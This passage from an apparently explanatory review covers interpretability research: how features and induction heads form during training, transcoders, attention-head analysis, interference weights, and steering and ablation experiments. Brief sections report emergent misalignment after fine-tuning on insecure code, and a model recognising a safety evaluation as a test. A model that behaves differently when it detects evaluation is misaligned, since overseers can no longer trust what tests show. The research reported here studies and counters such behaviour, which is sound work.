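Latents for plural nouns contributed first. Later, the model also used latents that mark phrases such as "near the desk" or the point where they end. Three of these each had the largest effect at different times, so the model kept changing how it did the task. Removing a few dozen of the top-ranked latents disrupted performance across checkpoints, and keeping only those largely preserved it. Random latents had much less effect. On a harder task, completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", removing the top latents also hurt performance, but keeping only those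 didn't restore it.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, compared three checkpoints at a time in models with about a billion parameters. For each latent, they estimated how much removing it would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb at each checkpoint. They then divided the size of each effect by the sum of all three:

$$\text{RelIE}_i^{(t)}=\frac{|\text{IE}_i^{(t)}|}{\sum_{s}|\text{IE}_i^{(s)}|}$$

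IE is the "indirect effect", the estimated change. A latent that matters equally at the first and last checkpoints but not at the middle one scores (0.5, 0, 0.5).

Pythia-1B improved from near chance to above 90% accuracy on subject-verb agreement between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, or roughly steps 64 to 2,000. This period includes the turning point that Ge and colleagues found. Bayazit and colleagues compared the checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens and scored how much individual latents mattered at each one. A latent for the fragment "-ans", as in "vans", mattered most at the first checkpoint, with scores of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15. A latent for plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students", scored 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30, and one for prepositions scored 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99.

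New features therefore kept becoming important long after accuracy had levelled off. These later features were also more general, representing grammatical categories rather than fragments of words. The scores are only shares, so a score of 0.99 doesn't mean that the latent had a large effect. People labelled the latents by hand, which involves some judgement.

Bayazit and colleagues saw a related shift in BLOOM, a multilingual model. After 6 billion tokens of training, many latents responded to only one language. Later, more of them responded to several languages. One latent, for example, responds to relative pronouns in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. The overlap was greatest between languages written in the Latin alphabet, and most of the latents Hindi shared with the other languages responded to punctuation.

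### Induction heads

The best-known change during training involves attention heads rather than latents. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a pair of heads that continue repeated sequences. Suppose "Mrs Dursley" has appeared in a text and the model now reaches "Mrs" again:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head has copied information about "Mrs" into the stream at "Dursley", which now records which token came before it.
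2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Mrs" looks for a token that followed "Mrs". It finds "Dursley", copies it, and makes it more likely to come next.

The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including random ones, so researchers test for induction heads by giving the model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row. At each token in the second copy, they measure how strongly a head attends to the token that followed that same token in the first copy.

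Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models with at least two layers, induction heads appeared suddenly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. At the same time, the models became much better at using earlier text, measured by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. This gap grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and stayed there for the rest of training. A gap of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th. The overall loss curve had a visible bump during the period when induction heads appeared.

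The same change made some predictions worse. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. After the change, the models were better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter".

Two things that happen together may still have separate causes, so Olsson and colleagues also changed when induction heads could form. Normally a head's key at token $j$ depends on the stream at that token, and a previous-token head must already have added information about token $j-1$. In their "smeared key" models, each head could mix the two keys directly:

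$$k'_j=s\,k_j+(1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

The model learned a value of $s$ between 0 and 1 for each head. The key at "Dursley" then contains part of the key for "Mrs", so a single layer can do what normally takes two. With this change, one-layer models got much better at using earlier text, which they otherwise never do. In deeper models, the improvement came earlier than usual.

This is good evidence that induction heads cause the improvement in small models. A one-layer model also improved, although it has no layers to combine. That counts against the alternative explanation that models simply learn to combine layers at this point, which would help with many tasks. Removing induction heads from small models also greatly reduced their use of earlier text. Olsson and colleagues did not remove induction heads from large models and had as few as 15 checkpoints for them, so they call that part of their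 evidence correlational.

The number of tokens needed varies with how the model is trained. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that induction heads start to form after about

$$N=e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

tokens, where $B$ is the number of texts per step and $C$ is their length in tokens. The predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed values, and the size of the model made no significant difference. For Pythia, with 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens per step, the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens, or step 390.

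Whether induction heads form also depends on the training data and context length. Aoyama and colleagues trained models on artificial text in which 10% of tokens repeated an earlier one. Induction heads formed when at least 30% of these repeats were followed by the same token as before, but not when 20% or fewer were. On natural text, models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never developed them.

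By this estimate, induction heads form in Pythia long before most of the induction features that Ge and colleagues found. The two results are compatible because Ge and colleagues looked for latents in one middle layer that satisfied a particular rule, and some of these may replace or refine earlier ones. In Pythia-160M, almost every checkpoint after step 2,000 had a latent for repeated text, though individual latents appeared and disappeared. Barez and colleagues describe work in which some induction heads later turned into "function vector" heads, which represent the task that examples in a prompt demonstrate.

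### Why formation can look both gradual and abrupt

Xu and colleagues describe feature formation as mostly gradual, while Olsson and colleagues describe a sudden change. Part of the disagreement comes from the time axis. Xu and colleagues use a logarithmic axis for their measure, where steps 1,000 to 10,000 take up about a fifth of Pythia's training. Those steps take up only 6% of a linear axis, so a curve that looks gradual on the logarithmic axis can look like a jump there.

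The choice of measure has a similar effect. Suppose a task requires ten correct tokens in a row, and the chance of getting each one right rises steadily from 70% to 80% to 90%. The chance of a fully correct answer then rises from 3% to 11% to 35%. Strict scoring like this makes some abilities seem to appear suddenly, but it doesn't explain every case. Barez and colleagues also cite sharp changes in continuous measures, and Olsson and colleagues use the difference between two losses, which is continuous too.

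A real jump in behaviour can also come from parts that change smoothly. Barez and colleagues describe a controlled experiment in which many heads gradually became more like induction heads, and their combined effect produced a sudden improvement. Grokking in the addition network is another example.

The cause of a jump may also be spread over a long period. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced induction heads back to the training texts that contributed most to them. Induction scores rose sharply, but the influential texts were spread evenly throughout training. Influential texts from before or after the jump were also effective when the researchers moved them into the period when the heads formed. So the jump doesn't seem to need special data at that moment.

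### Other random seeds and other models

The timing of these changes is fairly consistent between training runs. Ge and colleagues repeated their analysis on two more Pythia-160M models with different random seeds, and features again started forming around step 1,000. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with three seeds in each of six settings, and induction heads formed at nearly the same time across seeds. Barez and colleagues cite a larger comparison of Pythia runs with mostly consistent results, although a few runs developed quite differently.

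The location of induction heads is less predictable. In *What Survives the Reset* (2026), three runs of a small model with 144 heads developed 12 induction heads between them, and no two runs had one in the same position. Three runs that inherited starting weights from a single model trained on English had induction heads in only four positions, three of which were shared by all the runs. The task and the data thus seem to determine that induction heads will form, while the starting weights largely determine which heads become induction heads.

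Nearly all of this evidence comes from Pythia because few developers release checkpoints from early enough in training. The earliest public checkpoint of OLMo, another open model, comes after about 4 billion tokens, by which point induction heads have probably formed. Ge and colleagues found similar phases in a GPT-2 model, and Bayazit and colleagues also studied later stages of training in OLMo and BLOOM. But none of these studies followed features in a model with more than 12 billion parameters, so it isn't known whether much larger models develop in the same order.

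Even Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, or between 1,000 and 2,000, so "around step 1,000" can't be made much more precise. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports that the gaps were too wide to observe induction heads forming in detail. The researchers trained their own small transformer and saved it much more often.

### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more specific dataset, for example to turn a general model into an assistant. Comparing the models before and after raises the same matching problem. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses the original model's SAE to examine versions tuned on human preferences. The latents then have the same meaning in every comparison, but the SAE has no latents for features that fine-tuning created. A feature whose direction has moved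 will also seem weaker than it is. Barez and colleagues warn that drift can likewise make comparisons between models show differences that aren't real.

Some features that exist before fine-tuning may help predict its effects. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which features for "personas", the characters a model can adopt, predicted whether a fine-tuned model would become misaligned in this way.

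Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour without removing what it knows. Barez and colleagues contrast attempts to make trained models forget dangerous biological knowledge with an experiment that filtered proxies for such knowledge out of the training data. The models in that experiment never acquired the knowledge, and later fine-tuning had difficulty bringing it out. Models that have only learned to suppress such knowledge may still contain the relevant features.

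## Weights: how attention heads and MLP layers read features

A feature affects a model's behaviour only if a later part of the model reads it. Neurons and attention heads read the residual stream by multiplying it by their weights, so we can calculate which features they respond to.

### What a neuron responds to

A neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its input weights $w$ and adds a bias $b$. If the stream is a sum of features, $h=\sum_i\alpha_i\varphi_i$, the value before the non-linearity is

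$$w\cdot h+b=\sum_i\alpha_i\,(w\cdot\varphi_i)+b$$

Each feature contributes its strength times a fixed number, $w\cdot\varphi_i$, which we can treat as the weight from that feature to the neuron.

Suppose the stream has two dimensions and three features: "French" with direction (1, 0), "question" with (0, 1) and "legal language" with (0.6, −0.8). A neuron for French text might have $w=(2, 0)$ and $b=-1$. If only "French" is present, with strength 1, the neuron's value is 2 − 1 = 1. "Question" alone gives −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. But "legal language" alone at strength 1 gives 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, a false reading caused by its overlap with "French". At strength 2, the false reading is 1.4, which is higher than the value for "French" at strength 1.

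Training can remove this error by changing $w$ and leaving the direction for "French" alone. With $w=(2, 1.5)$, French text still gives 1, and legal language contributes 1.2 − 1.2 = 0 at any strength. But a question now gives 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.

Which $w$ is better depends on how common questions and legal language are. If the strengths vary independently, the best linear reading vector for feature $i$ is proportional to $C^{-1}\varphi_i$, where $C$ is the covariance matrix of $h$. In our example, this points along (0.8, 0.6) if there are never any questions, and along (1, 0) if there is never any legal language. If all three features vary equally, it points along about (0.96, 0.28). Earlier layers represent a feature by adding its direction to the stream, but the best direction for detecting it also depends on what else is in the stream. This is why sparse dictionaries have separate encoder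 and decoder directions.

Most transformers also rescale the stream before each attention or MLP part. A common version divides $h$ by its root-mean-square value and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. We can fold the constants into $w$, but the divisor depends on every feature present. Suppose "French" has strength 3 and is the only feature. The stream has length 3, so dividing by the length reduces the neuron's dot product with (2, 0) from 6 to 2. If we add "question" at strength 4, the length becomes 5 and the result drops to 1.2, even though the neuron's weight from "question" is zero. Researchers usually calculate the divisor for one input and hold it constant, so that the features' contributions add up again.

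### Transcoders

An SAE trained on an MLP layer's output can find features in that output, but it doesn't show how the layer computed them. An input feature can affect an output feature through thousands of neurons, each with its own non-linearity. Researchers can use a gradient to estimate how one feature affects another, but the estimate changes with the input. Suppose a latent for French questions has strength $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the strengths of "French" and "question". When $x_1=0.5$, a small increase in $x_1$ has no effect on the latent if $x_2=0$, but raises it by the same amount if $x_2=1$.

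Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a latent that depends on a feature for Polish surnames in one text. That result doesn't tell us whether English surnames would activate it too, or whether Polish surnames always do. To answer such questions from the weights, they used transcoders. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it learns to predict the layer's output from the layer's input:

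$$z_i=\text{ReLU}(v_i\cdot h+b_i),\qquad \text{MLP}(h)\approx c+\sum_i z_i\,u_i$$

The transcoder's loss is the squared error of this prediction plus a penalty on the strengths $z_i$. Training produces a wider MLP layer with few active units. In the example of French questions, one transcoder latent could have input weights of 1 from both features and a bias of −1, and the same weights and bias would apply to every input.

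The encoder direction $v_i$ reads the stream before the layer, and the decoder direction $u_i$ adds to the stream after it. If latent $i$ is in an earlier layer than latent $j$, it directly contributes

$$z_i\,(u_i\cdot v_j)$$

to latent $j$'s value on the same token. Only the first factor depends on the text. If a surname latent has strength 3 and the dot product is 0.5, it adds 1.5.

The same approach works for input tokens. The dot product of each token's embedding with $v_i$ shows which tokens directly activate the latent. For one latent in GPT-2, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that it responds to Eastern European surnames.

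Dunefsky and colleagues tested how much they could learn about a latent without reading the text that activates it. They picked a latent in the ninth of GPT-2's 12 layers and traced its inputs back to the first layer. The inputs came from latents for semicolons on the current token, and from latents for an opening bracket, surnames and years on earlier tokens. From these inputs, the researchers guessed that the latent responds to semicolons in citations. The text that activates it included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". Because they guessed before seeing this text, the match is stronger evidence than an explanation fitted to it afterwards.

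GPT-2 and two Pythia models predicted text at least as well with transcoders as with SAEs trained on MLP outputs when both had the same number of active latents. Transcoders also seem about as easy to interpret as SAEs. In a blind comparison with an SAE trained on MLP inputs, researchers found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents.

They also studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. In one important MLP layer, a few transcoder latents respond to years in particular ranges and raise the scores of later years. Keeping only a handful of these latents preserved most of the model's performance, and it took many more neurons to do the same. Adding the 24th latent, which raised the scores of all years equally, sharply reduced performance and erased this advantage. The comparison may also be unfair to neurons, since it ranked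 units only by how much they varied and set the ones it didn't keep to zero. When Arora and colleagues ranked neurons with a better method, they found much smaller circuits.

A transcoder's description is exact for the transcoder but only approximate for the model. In the modular addition networks, several different descriptions of the MLP layer predicted its outputs well, so a transcoder's accurate predictions don't prove that the original neurons perform the same steps.

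### Attention scores as pairs of features

An attention head reads two positions at once. Its score for attending from token $t$ to token $s$ is

$$\frac{(W_Qx_t)\cdot(W_Kx_s)}{\sqrt{d_h}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i^{(t)}\alpha_j^{(s)}\;\varphi_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\varphi_j$$

where $d_h$ is the number of dimensions in the head's queries and keys. Every feature at $t$ forms a pair with every feature at $s$, and each pair has a fixed weight.

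The opening "The athlete that the managers like" needs a singular verb. Suppose "like" has the feature "main verb comes next" with strength 2, "athlete" has "main subject" with strength 2, and "managers" has "office work" with strength 3. The weight between "main verb comes next" and "main subject" is 1 (including the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$). The weight between "main verb comes next" and "office work" should be zero, but overlap within the head makes it 0.4. "Athlete" then scores 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 and "managers" scores 2 × 3 × 0.4 = 2.4. If these are the only two tokens, the softmax gives "athlete" 83% of the attention, compared with 98% without the overlap. If "office work" had strength 5, both tokens would score 4 and get equal attention.

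What the head copies depends on its other two matrices. Through it, feature $j$ at token $s$ contributes

$$A_{t,s}\,\alpha_j^{(s)}\,(w\cdot W_OW_V\varphi_j)$$

to a later neuron with input weights $w$. Suppose this neuron responds to copied number information, with a weight of +1 for "singular" and −1 for "plural", and both features have strength 1. It receives 0.83 − 0.17 = 0.66, whereas without the overlap it would receive 0.96. So a false match in the attention score also copies some information from the wrong noun.

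Dunefsky and colleagues used the second formula to trace features through heads, but they took the attention weights $A$ as given. Their method could identify what a head copied from a token but not why it attended to that token. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote the stream at both positions as a sum of SAE latents, a constant and the SAE's error, multiplied out the sums, and ranked the resulting pairs by size.

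In basic attention, these terms add up exactly to the score. Many models rotate queries and keys according to their positions, so the weight between two features also depends on the distance between the tokens. A token's own score doesn't fully explain how much attention it gets, because it can get more when other tokens score lower.

Kamath and colleagues applied the method to a short text that mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", which Haiku completes with "Sue". In the heads responsible, the "Mary" feature at the current token matched the "token after Mary" feature at the earlier "Sue". The "name of an aunt or uncle" feature was present at both tokens and also matched itself. Mixed pairs, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", contributed little, so these heads add up the results of at least two separate tests. In a simpler version with "Aunt Sally",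 removing the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys alone made the model predict generic aunt names instead of "Sally".

They also asked Haiku whether a banana is yellow. They found one set of heads that attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another that does so when they don't. They found no clear evidence that the model retrieves the colour of bananas and compares it with "yellow". The pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the attention score in the first set and lowers it in the second, while "red" and "banana" does the reverse. When the researchers weakened "yellow" and added "red" in the queries of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to check "18+5=23", where a feature for numbers that are 5 apart matches "5".

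### What heads do on ordinary text

A head that checks bananas on one prompt may do something else on most text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined heads of the same model on a broad range of text. One induction head matches rhymes. At the end of a line, "gleam" attends to the line break after "dream", because a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line matches one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copies the line break as an ordinary induction head copies a repeated word, so the two differ only in the matching step.

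Another head, already known to help measure the width of a line, has three unrelated jobs. It attends from one line break to an earlier one, from the end of a long word to its beginning, and from the last three digits of a year to its first digit. The pairs of features suggested that the third job covers all years from 1000 to 1999, but when each year was tested, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. Even a correct list of the most important pairs can therefore fail to predict where a head stops responding.

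Some heads have a single job broader than any one example suggests. A head that had seemed to select multiple-choice answers also acts on sentiment labels and on speakers in a dialogue. The features it reads, such as "correct answer", are nearly perpendicular in the stream, but $W_K$ maps them to similar directions, so the head can respond to them in the same way. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has one general job, finding content that the text is about to repeat, but they aren't certain because they examined only a few examples in detail.

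They measured the geometry most precisely for a head that picks out a place that doesn't belong. They gave the model 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. In the residual stream, directions for countries and their own cities had an average cosine similarity of +0.17. The head's query and key matrices reversed this relationship, giving an average similarity of −0.47 between a country's query and its own cities' keys, and about zero for cities elsewhere.

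The head's behaviour on ordinary text was less clear. In one text about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied features for Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to that "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08. The words alone can't explain this connection, because the head is responding to features copied from other tokens.

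These analyses depend on a dictionary, so they miss whatever it omits. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing the keys of tokens that match a query on a chosen property with the keys of tokens that don't. The method averages the products $qk^\top$ for each group, subtracts one average from the other, and finds the directions that account for the difference. In a small artificial head, it recovered the right number of dimensions for two properties when the head had enough dimensions for both, but otherwise the properties shared dimensions.

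In Llama 3.1 8B, some attention heads pick out the items in a list that belong to a requested category. Each of the five categories tested, such as fruits and animals, needed only one dimension. In a second task, the model read lists of objects in boxes and had to say which box held the jam. Some heads match both the jam's place in the list, using two or three dimensions, and its identity, using nine or ten. Swapping both sets of dimensions between the right box and a wrong one moved most of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping either set alone moved less. In the category task, swapping all five dimensions still left some attention in place, so those heads must also use other information. The method finds only properties that researchers think to test.

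Other researchers are trying to split up attention without choosing the properties first. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) replaces an attention layer with many small heads, only a few of which are active at a time. Each head has a one-dimensional output, but groups of heads share higher-dimensional query and key weights. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* combines such heads with transcoders for Qwen3-1.7B, so that both the attention and the MLP in a layer have sparse replacements.

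### Large weights with no useful effect

When features outnumber dimensions, nearly every decoder direction overlaps slightly with nearly every encoder direction. Most pairs of features therefore have a non-zero weight between them, whether or not the connection is useful. Researchers use the term "interference weights" for weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. These weights make it harder to understand a whole model by listing the weights between its features, even if we know what the features are.

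In small artificial networks, Olah and colleagues found that useful weights and interference weights can be similar in size, so ignoring the small ones doesn't separate them. Comparing two networks trained from different random starting weights helped more, because the useful weights were consistently positive in both, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer trained on text and code. The transformer had no normalisation, so they could multiply its matrices together to get fixed weights between tokens, positions, transcoder latents and outputs. This produced about 331 million weights from a model with 2.9 million parameters.

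Some of these weights connect the token "IN" directly to possible next tokens. The largest is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so any effect this weight has makes the predictions worse. Both ends of the connection are tokens, so this example doesn't depend on a learned dictionary.

A large weight may matter little if other parts of the model already make its target very unlikely. Multiplying a probability of one in a billion by ten barely changes a prediction. Turner and colleagues therefore estimated how much each weight affects the model's output probabilities, using

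$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

where $a$ lists the weight's contributions to the score of every possible next token, and the variance weights each token by its probability $p$. They called this the weight's effectiveness. Separately, they measured its helpfulness, which is how much the loss rises when they remove it.

The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". But large weights aren't always misleading. For a latent that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights promote parts of Chinese characters and are helpful. Across the model, nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful, while moderately effective weights included helpful and harmful ones.

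Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only about 0.01. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07 and still left around 50 million weights in a one-layer model. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights lowered the loss on average, though often by very little. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, but even that is about 8 million weights. They suspect that other units, such as tokens grouped by language or part of speech, would give a simpler description.

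Individual weights can also be hard to interpret on their own. One latent in this model is active mainly on line breaks in code, yet its direct weight from the line-break token is only slightly positive. Its strongest negative weights come from other kinds of whitespace. Attention to nearby code raises the latent's value on all these tokens, and the negative weights keep it inactive on the other whitespace.

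In larger models, measuring every weight this way would take too much compute, so researchers use estimates that take less, such as a weight's average contribution when its target is active. That estimate can miss inhibition. If one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, and the connection looks useless.

### Latents that track inputs and latents that drive outputs

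A latent's encoder determines when it is active, and its decoder determines what it changes. Labels based only on the text that activates a latent can therefore miss what it does. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a latent that makes a model produce words about reputation but activates on text with no simple pattern.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored the input and output sides of latents from Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They listed the 20 tokens that each latent's decoder direction most directly promotes. A latent's input score is the share of its strongest activations that fall on those tokens. Its output score measures how likely the model is to produce one of those tokens when the researchers greatly strengthen the latent on a neutral prompt.

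Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of each model, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Latents in between scored low on both, perhaps because they mainly affect other features.

A latent with a low output score can still affect what the model writes. One latent in layer 8 is active on the word "primary" and has an output score of almost zero. Strengthening it a great deal made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". Later layers evidently read this latent as information about the current word, not as a signal to output "primary". By contrast, the decoder of a latent in layer 22 promotes "hair", and strengthening that latent moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

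This difference matters for steering. Arad and colleagues report that selecting latents with high output scores makes steering two to three times as effective, but that figure compares their results with another team's lower baseline. In their own tests on two layers of Gemma 2 9B, selection raised the combined score for relevance, fluency and following instructions from 0.29 to 0.55 on one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 on the other. Asking for the concept in the prompt instead scored about 1.07.

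*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing the latents whose activations best match a behaviour isn't the best way to steer. Latents with directions similar to a probe's often steer about as well as the top-ranked ones, possibly because the SAE has split one feature into several latents.

Information about outputs can also improve labels. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compares labels based on the text that activates a latent with labels based on the tokens the latent promotes. The output-based labels predicted a latent's effects better, and combining the two kinds worked best overall. The promoted tokens also helped find text that activated some latents previously thought to be dead.

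## Interventions: what changes when a feature is changed

A latent's label and weights suggest what it does. Researchers test this by changing the latent's strength while the model is running and seeing how the output changes.

### Removing, adding and swapping

Suppose a latent has strength $f_i$ and decoder direction $\hat\varphi_i$. Three basic experiments all use the same edit:

$$h'=h+(a-f_i)\,\hat\varphi_i$$

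This sets the latent's strength to $a$ and leaves the rest of the activation alone, including the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

Ablation sets $a$ to zero. If the model can no longer do something, the latent was necessary for it. Steering sets $a$ to a value the text wouldn't produce, usually a high one. If the model starts to write about the latent's concept, the latent is sufficient to cause that behaviour. Patching sets $a$ to the latent's strength on another input. If the two inputs are "The teacher near the desk" and "The teachers near the desk", patching tests whether the latent carries the difference between singular and plural.

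An effect is specific if unrelated behaviour stays the same, which researchers have to measure separately. Patching between closely matched inputs makes specific effects easier to achieve, because it leaves most of what the inputs share unchanged.

### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

In the best-known steering experiment, from 2024, Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its normal maximum, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. They had labelled the latent using texts that activate it but steered the model on a prompt that didn't, so the match between the label and the effect is further evidence that the label is right.

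Their latents for code had more precise effects. When they set the latent for code errors to three times its maximum, the model produced an invented error message for a correct program. At minus five times the maximum, it ignored a misspelled variable and output the result that the corrected program would produce. When they gave the model a function that multiplies 1 by 2 and set the latent for addition to five times its maximum, it output 3 and described the function as returning a sum.

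Ablation gives better evidence about how the model normally uses a latent. For the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", Templeton and colleagues removed each active latent in turn and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five latents with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The California latent was the 97th most active, so activity was a poor guide to importance on this prompt.

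When the prompt asked for the team's biggest rival instead, the Bryant and Lakers latents had the largest effects, while the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect. Which latents mattered therefore depended on what the question required. Templeton and colleagues describe the example as somewhat cherry-picked, and they found no interesting intermediate steps on some other prompts.

### Latents against simpler ways of steering

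Researchers can steer a model without an SAE. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes a case from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour, but it had identified the situation as a test. Researchers took the difference between its activations on prompts about being in a test and on prompts about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activations, it seemed to stop treating the situation as a test, so they could try to measure its behaviour again. Nanda concludes that simple methods work better than SAEs when researchers already know which concept they want.

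Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B in *AxBench*. For each of four layers, they took 500 concepts from the labels of public SAE latents, and steered the model towards each concept while it responded to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a response that only repeats "bridge" scores zero if it ignores the instruction.

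They also measured how well each method detects a concept in text. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
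| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probes were among the best at detecting concepts and the worst at steering. Choosing latents with labelled examples improved their detection a lot but not their steering. This fits the theory that the vector that measures a concept needn't be the one that changes it. With every method, stronger steering made the model follow instructions less well.

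Arad and colleagues replied that latents do better when researchers choose them for their effect on the output, and this selection did raise the scores in their tests. But even before selection, latents scored 0.29 and 0.39 on two layers for which AxBench had reported 0.19 and 0.14. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain this difference, which on the second layer is three times as large as the gain from selection.

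Wrong labels may be a bigger problem than wrong latents. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled latents using the tags people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A latent could be labelled "baseball" if it was active on posts with that tag and inactive on most others. With labels from several of these sites, steering did about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, but worse than prompting. Steering improved only modestly when they also selected latents for their effect on the output.

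Jørgensen and Hansen tested only the latents that best matched common tags. Prompting also scored higher with these labels, so some of the improvement may come from easier concepts. They call steering a form of "controlled damage" that is more useful for checking a label than for controlling a model.

AxBench tests how useful latents are. A latent that the model uses can still score badly if its label is wrong. A high score doesn't prove that the model uses the latent either, because steering with it may change the output through a mechanism that the model doesn't ordinarily use.

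### How large a push is

Ten times a latent's maximum is a state that no text in the sample produced. Even an ablation can push a neuron outside its normal range. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such changes on one scale. They studied models that judge whether a statement is true, and paired each statement with a version of the opposite truth value. If a neuron has value $f(x)$ on one statement and $f(x')$ on its partner, then setting it to $a$ gives a dose of

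$$\lambda=\frac{2(a-m)}{f(x)-f(x')},\qquad m=\frac{f(x)+f(x')}{2}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, −1 gives it the partner's value, and 0 puts it halfway between them.

Suppose a neuron has the value 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner. On a dose scale where 1 is a statement's own value and −1 is its partner's, setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −4 on the true statement, far beyond the false statement's value. On the false statement, the dose is +4, so "removing" the neuron exaggerates the low value that already indicated the statement was false. Replacing the neuron's value with its average over many statements is safer, but it can still give a large dose on pairs where the two values are close together.

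In the models that Ahmad and colleagues studied, the effects on later components were roughly linear for doses between −1 and 1 but levelled off at more extreme doses. The effect of a large dose is therefore a poor guide to what a feature does at its normal strength.

### Compensation after a removal

When researchers remove one component, later components often restore part of the output. This effect, called self-repair or the Hydra effect, can make an important component look unimportant.

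Ahmad and colleagues argue that the later components aren't reacting to damage. Suppose neuron A adds 10 to the score of the right answer, and neuron B always subtracts 0.4 times A's contribution. Together they add 6. If we remove A, B's subtraction disappears too, so the score falls by 6 rather than 10. B has followed the same rule throughout, even though it seems to have compensated for the loss.

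The researchers tested this idea in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, in each of which one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the correct verdict. They varied the dose on these neurons and measured the contributions of 81 later units. Of these units, 68 changed reliably with the dose, and 52 of those worked against the original neurons. Straight lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at two other doses with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91. A backup that switched on only after serious damage would have produced a flat line and then a rise.

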